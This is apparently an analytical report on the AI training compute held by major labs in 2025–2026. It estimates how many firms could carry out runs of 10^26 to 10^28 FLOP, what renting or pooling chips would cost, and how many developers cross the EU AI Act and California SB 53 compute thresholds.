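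By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, far more than SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, the largest owner of AI chips, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Those chips are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, and renting them out would reduce SpaceXAI's share to roughly 0.8 million if SpaceX's fleet had not grown since mid-2026 (own arithmetic). A smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI reduces it slightly further. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

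No one has published a full list of compute users for any date in 2026. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. If Anthropic got all of that and gave up no other compute, it had at least 1.67 million H100e by the middle of the year, including Colossus 1 (own arithmetic). Its longer-term contracts are much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* mentions up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and another 5 with Google and the chip company Broadcom. That capacity will arrive over several years, so it doesn't count as a present holding.

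OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects this spending to more than triple OpenAI's capacity, which would bring it to over 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2026 (own arithmetic). That would be more than Google owned a year earlier.

The list of owners may also soon need to include Anthropic, which Epoch AI says plans to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's. If it continued to do so after the purchase, it would credit Google with chips that Anthropic owns.

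## Judging which firms could carry out a run of a given size

The roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would be enough for about 550 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP if divided evenly, with each run using 29,000 H100s for 100 days (own arithmetic). Probably only about a dozen firms could carry out such a run.

The main reason is that a few firms hold far more than one run's worth of chips. OpenAI had enough for 60 of these runs, and the five largest American laboratories together had enough for about 210 but count as only five firms (own arithmetic). Epoch AI suggests that much of the remaining compute goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run openly released models, and to systems for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. A firm also can't use all its chips for one run.

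### How much of a fleet one run can take

A final training run, the one that produces a released model, has to share a laboratory's chips with users' requests and the experiments that determine how to train the next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much research compute goes to final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with what it would have cost to train the models each company released, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

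| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2%.

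These shares are averages over a year, but a run occupies its chips for only part of one. While the run lasts, its share of the fleet is higher:

share of fleet = share of research compute in final runs × research share of all compute × (365 ÷ days)

OpenAI's $5 billion was about three quarters of its reported cloud spending in 2024. If all the money for final runs had gone into one 100-day run, that run would have taken up about 26% of the fleet. If OpenAI had split its spending evenly between research and serving customers, as it did in 2025, the figure would be 18% (own arithmetic). Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, not FLOP, and that final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. Spending is the better measure here because it tracks the chip time a run takes from other work.

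GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. Epoch AI thinks the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would have been 20 to 50% of the fleet (own arithmetic). A young company with few users can commit a larger share. Grok 3's run probably took up most of xAI's main site.

A laboratory can therefore reasonably commit up to a quarter of its fleet to one run if it wants to carry on with its normal business, and up to half if it is willing to disrupt it. Both limits are conventions, and a firm could exceed them if it had to. Under the one-quarter rule, a firm needs at least 117,000 H100e to count as capable of a 10^26 FLOP run. This rule alone lowers the maximum number of capable firms from 550 to about 137 (own arithmetic).

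### The count at 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP

The table shows how much of each laboratory's fleet a 100-day run would take, using Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, so a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 293,000 H100s (own arithmetic).

| Laboratory | Fleet, H100e | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.7% | 17% | 168% |
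| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.8% | 18% | 185% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 2.5% | 24.6% | 246% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 2.9% | 29% | 294% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4.8% | 48% | 476% |

At 10^27 FLOP, the one-quarter rule admits OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-half rule admits all five.

Anthropic has about an even chance of being among the three laboratories that qualify. The one-quarter rule requires a fleet of 1.17 million H100e, just below Anthropic's median estimate. If the roughly one-tenth of its chips that serve Claude through cloud partners are excluded, the run would take 27% of Anthropic's remaining fleet, and only two laboratories would qualify. OpenAI would qualify even at the low end of its 90% interval. SpaceXAI's whole interval is below the threshold, while the intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta include it. Assuming lognormal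 distributions, the expected number of qualifying laboratories is about 2.7 (own arithmetic).

The assumptions about the run matter even more than the uncertainty about the fleets. The next table shows this report's own calculations, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Run of 10^27 FLOP | H100s needed | Laboratories, one-quarter rule | Laboratories, one-half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 293,000 | 3 | 5 |
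| 25% utilisation instead | 468,000 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 days instead | 488,000 | 0 | 4 |
| 8-bit instead | 146,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 270 days instead | 108,000 | 5 | 5 |

The count under the one-quarter rule can therefore range from zero to five with no change in who holds the chips. The one-half rule gives four or five in every row, so it is the steadier way to count firms for a run of this size.

A run of 10^28 FLOP would need 2.9 million H100s for 100 days. That is more than any of the five laboratories had, and more than the top of Google DeepMind's interval, 2.55 million. Google as a whole had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, but the run would have used 86% of them, leaving little for cloud customers, search or advertising. Such a run would have been possible in late 2025 only under much more favourable assumptions. If it used 8-bit arithmetic and lasted 270 days, it would have taken 31% of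 OpenAI's fleet, 34% of Google DeepMind's and 46% of Anthropic's (own arithmetic).

The number of laboratories able to carry out a 10^27 FLOP run had probably risen by autumn 2026. Anthropic had perhaps 1.67 million H100e by the middle of the year, and the run would take 18% of that, which is within the one-quarter rule. Meta's laboratory probably passed the rule too, because it needed only 17% more compute and the world's stock was growing about 2.6-fold that year. SpaceXAI probably did not, because SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google leave it with roughly 0.8 million H100e, and the run would take 37% of those (own arithmetic). The best estimate for autumn 2026 is four laboratories under the one-quarter rule and five under the one-half rule.

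### The count at 10^26 FLOP

Each of the five laboratories could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP with less than 5% of its fleet. The number of firms capable of a run this size therefore depends on those with less compute, whose holdings are much less certain.

A test by Nvidia shows that such a run takes relatively few new chips. The company trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at a sustained 13 × 10^18 operations a second, according to a Russian news report, *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). At that speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in 89 days (own arithmetic). Nvidia was demonstrating its software and did not complete such a run, but the test confirms that it has the hardware.

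Chinese firms rent much of their best hardware abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in South-East Asia and that ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar leases. Moonshot, a smaller Chinese developer, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, though to serve users rather than to train models. Blackwell is Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100 generation, and each chip provides about 2.5 H100e of compute.

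The table compares these and other holdings with the 29,000 H100s that a 100-day run needs. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the average number of H100s that each firm could have rented with its disclosed research spending at $1.50 to $3 an hour (own arithmetic).

| Firm and basis of the figure | H100e | Share taken by a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, if a tenth of its fleet serves its own models | 350,000 | 8% |
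| Tencent, the Oracle lease alone, if the chips are Blackwells | 250,000 | 12% |
| Tesla, its own figure for September 2025 | 120,000 | 24% |
| Moonshot, one cluster of 8,000 Blackwells | 20,000 | 145% |
| Z.ai, average in 2024–25 | 8,000–16,000 | 180–360% |
| MiniMax, average in 2024–25 | 5,000–11,000 | 270–550% |

Microsoft, Tencent and Tesla pass the one-quarter rule, though Tesla barely does. If Tencent's chips are older ones equivalent to H100s, its lease alone passes only the one-half rule. Moonshot may have other chips, so its row doesn't show whether it could carry out the run. The evidence against MiniMax and Z.ai is stronger, because a single run would have used most or all of the research compute that either company bought in a year.

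Adding Nvidia, Amazon, ByteDance and Alibaba to Microsoft, Tencent, Tesla and the five laboratories gives twelve capable firms. Amazon is included only because of the size of its fleet, and ByteDance and Alibaba because of the size of the leases they are seeking. Chinese companies officially held about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Without smuggled or rented chips, that is enough for at most eight firms to pass the one-quarter rule (own arithmetic).

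Twelve may be too low because a single large lease can give another firm enough compute. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes 50 or 100 megawatts as typical of the four- or five-year contracts that AI laboratories sign. These supply about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 chips. The smaller contract equals about 61,000 H100e, which just passes the one-half rule at 10^26 FLOP, and the larger equals about 121,000, which just passes the one-quarter rule (own arithmetic). A well-funded start-up could sign one without appearing in any public estimate of chip holdings. Even twelve is well above the number of firms with a model known to have reached 10^26 FLOP, which was two in mid-2025.

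### Renting the chips

A firm without its own chips could rent them for a single run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, whether the firm uses 29,000 chips for 100 days or half as many for 200. The cost depends on the type of rental.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year contracts, the type it considers most sensitive to shortages. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two later figures, one for completed rentals and one for advertised prices, but doesn't name the indexes behind them. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prices for H100s reserved and paid for in advance. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations.

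| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |
| Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $248 million |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $419 million |

The best current estimate of the run's cost is about $190 million, because it reflects what customers actually paid. The run would cost about the same on newer chips. It would take 26 million GB300-hours at the speed Nvidia reached in its test. The similar B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, so the run would cost $188 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s at the October price would cost $1.9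 billion (own arithmetic).

The $190 million covers only the final run. If final runs take 10 to 23% of research compute, as Denain and Wu found, compute for the whole programme would cost between about $850 million and $2 billion (own arithmetic). A latecomer might spend less on experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on their models' output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training, and MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did, which is consistent with a saving on experiments. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show how much a latecomer saves.

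Firms that could pay for enough chips have often been unable to find them. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis, which helps laboratories find chips, struggled to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, because half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI laboratories held most of the large new clusters on long contracts and were also renewing their contracts for older H100s. A buyer looking for 29,000 chips needed about 450 times as many as SemiAnalysis was trying to rent.

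Contract terms raise the price further. Most large specialist cloud companies prefer to rent for at least a year, though the run lasts only 100 days. A one-year contract for 29,000 H100s at the March 2026 price would cost about $600 million, nearly four times the cost of the hours the run needs. A four-year contract would cost $2.4 billion, and smaller laboratories were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of that length, or at least $480 million here (own arithmetic). A buyer could use the remaining time for experiments or sublet the chips, as SemiAnalysis had heard some renters were doing, but it would still need the credit of a much larger company than one that could afford only the $190 million.

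By late November 2026 the evidence on the shortage was mixed. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Nvidia's finance chief as saying that customers renewing contracts for H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, though Nvidia benefits from the impression that its old chips hold their value. B300 prices, meanwhile, fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, and *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rental prices by as much as 35%.

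The B300 decline is partly political. The US government announced in November that it would stop data centres everywhere from giving Chinese firms remote access to chips they can't legally buy. Asian providers that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American buyers instead. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware. American firms can therefore rent enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run more easily than before, while a Chinese firm with the same money may find no legal seller. If the new rule covers existing leases, it could also remove Tencent's Oracle chips from the count.

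Donated computing can help developers that cannot afford such a contract, but on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training a model called Marin with chip time from the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic).

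### Pooling chips over the internet

Many small owners could instead combine their chips over the internet, though slow connections are the main difficulty. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

Most pooled runs get around this by exchanging results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress the changes, for example by sending only the largest ones. But the loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation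 to 10,000 participants gives a factor of six.

The largest pooled run by training compute may be Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls it the largest completed pooled run "by a wide margin". It may have the most parameters by that margin, but its lead in compute is uncertain because Epoch AI had already put earlier pooled runs at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the result to an ordinary language model of 2023 or 2024.

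Orion-100B, which the company Macrocosmos announced in June 2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's promotional article *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest run of its kind, but also says it used 48 A100s. Those chips would need a full year at peak speed to match Covenant-72B's training compute (own arithmetic), so Orion-100B is very unlikely to be the largest by training compute.

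Pooled runs can still exclude small owners. Covenant-72B had about 20 participants at a time, and each used eight Nvidia B200 chips because it had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost at about $50 an hour per participant, which excludes almost everyone. Splitting the model between participants allows smaller machines to join. Pluralis, which develops this approach, trained a model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

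Covenant-72B's roughly 160 chips would take more than 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of the network's speed is several times higher, but the run would still take three and a half years at that speed. The 2026 count at 10^26 FLOP therefore should not include any pooled network.

That could change before pooled runs catch up with the largest runs. Epoch AI found that the training compute of pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, to judge whether enough people would take part. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for a run of about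 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A pooled run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably have to pay its participants, and would then compete for chips with the laboratories that are renting them.

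## Counting developers above a fixed legal threshold

About a dozen firms have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the laws on large AI models mostly apply to firms that have trained such a model. Counting those firms means comparing estimates of training compute with each law's definition, then grouping the models by developer. Most of the error comes from the compute estimates, though differences between the definitions also change the count.

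### Whom the laws cover

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure that in advance, so Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

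The provider can contest the presumption. It bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate models itself, including models below 10^25 FLOP, according to the guidelines as reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The legal count therefore depends partly on decisions that outsiders may not see.

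The number of developers above the threshold also depends on which operations count. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, notes that the Act counts activities meant to improve a model before deployment but leaves it unclear which ones qualify. It recommends including all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the deployed model. This choice matters for models near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 20% of its total compute, and with the same split, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would total exactly 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic).

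A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for this at more than a third of 10^25 FLOP used for the modification. That takes about 1,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly $6.4 million at the October 2026 rental price (own arithmetic). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, assumed that no existing modification was that large. If such modifications became common, the number of covered companies could grow without any newcomer training a large model from scratch. Companies that keep a model in-house may also be covered, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

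California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company therefore qualifies when it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26, which may be months before outsiders hear of the model.

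Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's compute total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so reinforcement learning counts too. Suppose OpenAI built its reasoning model o3 on GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. o3 would cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold if the additional training took more than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic).

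All frontier developers in California must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with less revenue than that could still meet the compute test for frontier developers by using investors' money, since renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. It would then have only the first two duties.

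New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered only developers that met both a compute threshold and a $100 million minimum for spending on compute. The spending test would have excluded few developers at 10^26 FLOP, because renting H100s for a run of that size would have cost about $119 million even at the low prices of October 2025. An amended version takes effect in January 2027.

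The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which was the basis for the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique by the language model developer Cohere, notes that the order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data.

### The count at 10^25 FLOP

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers. The table groups the developers by each one's highest numerical estimate (own count).

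| Developer | Models | Highest estimate, FLOP | Label of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
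| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |

Stricter or looser rules for including a model change the totals as follows (own count).

| Models included | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 33 | 12 |
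| All except Speculative entries | 23 | 12 |
| High-precision entries only | 9 | 7 |
| All except estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 or less | 28 | 9 |
| All 33 plus the 22 borderline models | 55 | 12 to 34 |

Removing the ten Speculative entries doesn't change the number of developers, because all ten come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which have other models on the list. Keeping only High-precision entries gives a much worse count because it removes all three developers, even though it seems more cautious. The labels show how well outsiders know a model's compute, not how likely the model is to exceed 10^25.

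The margin by which each developer's largest model exceeds the threshold is more useful than the number of developers above it. The largest models from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are within about 10% of the threshold, so a small error in the compute figures could remove any of these developers from the count. Inflection's reported figure is 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Act requires more than 10^25.

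Inflection has also stopped competing at this scale, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Excluding it brings the number of developers still training such models to 11, though it belongs in a count of all those that have ever trained one. The count for the EU would fall to eight if Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei don't offer their listed models there.

Epoch AI thinks the 22 borderline models are probably below the threshold but can't be sure. If all of them were above it and each came from a different new developer, the count would reach 34. The actual count will be lower, partly because some of the models come from companies already on the list, such as ByteDance, which made the video model Seedance. Kling, another borderline video model, would add its Chinese developer, Kuaishou, to the count.

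A developer could also be missing from both lists. Epoch AI searched recent releases, test leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For language models, it looked for scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25. It also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none. This method works well for public chatbots, but it can't find a model that its developer never released or tested publicly.

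### Updating the count for 2026

Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025. Most of the best-known models released since then come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which are already on the list, so these models don't change the number of developers. An updated count depends on how many other companies have crossed the threshold for the first time.

Training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold has become fairly cheap. It takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which would cost $19 million at the October 2026 price (own arithmetic). Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla, Alibaba and Tencent all appear to have enough compute for a run ten times larger, yet none of them is on the list. Alibaba had come close by 2024 with Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 27% more compute would have crossed the threshold (own arithmetic).

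Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot, are also plausible candidates. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken 27 to 55% of the research compute that MiniMax could rent on average in 2024–25, and about 15% of one of the Blackwell clusters that Moonshot discussed renting (own arithmetic). Adding these two and the five larger companies to the original 12 gives 19.

But having the chips doesn't prove that any of these companies has trained such a model. A very large model can take less than 10^25 FLOP to train if it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. By the usual formula, a model with 40 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP only after about 42 trillion training tokens (own arithmetic). Open Athena's Marin, with 535 billion total parameters, will take only a quarter of 10^25 FLOP to train.

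A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 12 to 19 developers, with about 15 as a working figure. The range is a judgement about named companies, so an unknown start-up could push the true number above it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. That could still mean only a few new developers, because the leading companies release several models a year.

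### The count at 10^26 FLOP

Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The table adds evidence on other models from the five largest American laboratories.

| Developer | Best evidence | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 from hardware, 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores | Probably |
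| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | About even odds in mid-2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no numerical estimate | Unknown in mid-2025 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 and still in training | Probably not in mid-2025 |

xAI is the safest entry because even the lower forum estimate for Grok 3, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is three times the threshold. OpenAI's place depends on the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Even with the fewest chips and the shortest run in that estimate, the model falls below 10^26 only if utilisation was under about 33% (own arithmetic). For Claude Opus 4, the threshold sits exactly in the middle of the plausible range on a logarithmic scale, so the evidence supports neither answer.

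The number of developers above the threshold in mid-2025 is one if the count includes only well-supported cases, two if it follows the list, and three if it also includes the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. Including Google could raise the count to four.

Estimates for 2026 are scarcer, but the largest laboratories can now train models well above the threshold. Even if the forum guesses for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are ten times too high, both models are still above 10^26. As of autumn 2026, four or five developers have most likely crossed the threshold. The count could be three if Google and Meta both kept their runs below it, or seven if two of the other capable firms have completed a run above it.

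The count under California's law could be slightly higher, because it includes developers whose training runs are still under way. The revenue test probably doesn't distinguish among the five laboratories, because all of them belong to large businesses or are now large businesses themselves. xAI's revenue total includes that of its parent, SpaceX.

### Comparison with other people's figures

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it describes as "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs".

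The two statements can't both be right. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with enough revenue, and a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. With no such model completed, there could be five to eight large frontier developers only if that many companies had runs above 10^26 in progress. That would be hard to believe if 10^26 were several orders of magnitude beyond current runs. Even two orders of magnitude would put the largest runs at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

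The claim about current models is wrong, since Grok 3 had passed the threshold seven months before the governor signed the law. Brookings may have reached its contradictory result by treating the revenue test as a separate way of coming under the law, because it lists companies with over $500 million in revenue in addition to frontier models. Five to eight is still plausible and is close to the four or five estimated here for autumn 2026, although Microsoft's inclusion suggests that the number reflects how many companies can train such models more than how many are known to have done so.

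The EU figure of 5 to 15 providers partly describes the scope that the code's drafters wanted. In their statement on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they assumed this range because they thought the obligations should cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or clarify its scope so that this would remain true. The figure of about 15 for late 2026 is still within their range, but it would be wrong to treat the agreement as a successful forecast.

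The Commission should eventually settle the European count, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires it to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*). No official list seems to be public yet. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't name any models.

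The AI Office already knows more than outsiders. Providers have had to notify it of these models since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, so the Office must have some idea of who they are. Its information may also be months ahead of any public list. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, and the Act requires them to notify the Office within two weeks of knowing.

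Notifications would still miss a developer that stayed silent. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A list of capable actors helps regulators decide which companies to check. The researchers doubt that thorough checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements.

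### Whether the EU should raise its threshold

Under the Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption.

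The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. In May, its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

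Amendments to the Act that took effect in July didn't suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month, attributes the year's amendments to problems such as missing technical standards, not to any change in the compute threshold.

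Supporters of a higher threshold argue that 10^25 FLOP no longer picks out the most advanced models. The largest known run is about 50 times that size. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because the current threshold captures older models that probably don't pose systemic risks, and regulators, who can evaluate only a limited number of models, have to spend time on them. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The code's drafters were also worried about regulators' capacity and recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

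*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, makes the same request for a threshold of 10^26, arguing that the current one covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. On Epoch AI's list, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt Mistral, the only one of the 12 developers based in the EU (own count). France and Germany therefore have an industrial interest in a higher threshold, whatever its merits for safety.

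The mid-2025 data don't support using a threshold of 10^26 to cover 10 to 20 models. Two listed models had estimates above it, or three if GPT-4.5's hardware estimate is included. Even if all eight models without a numerical estimate were above it, the total would be only 11. A threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 would have covered 10 models with estimates and up to 8 without, which fits the aim much better (own count). By late 2026, a threshold of 10^26 may cover enough models, but there are too few estimates to check.

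There is also a safety argument against raising the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute, which on its own would justify lowering the threshold over time. Most of the best-performing models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic), so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. The drafters of the EU code gave o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models that the obligations cover, but no compute estimate shows either model to be above 10^26.

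Developers can also improve models in ways that add little to the compute counted toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine fine-tuning, expanding an existing model, using more compute when a model answers questions, and several ways of reusing one model to train another. For example, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may stay below the threshold while gaining much of the larger one's ability. Any threshold has this problem, but a higher one leaves more room for it.

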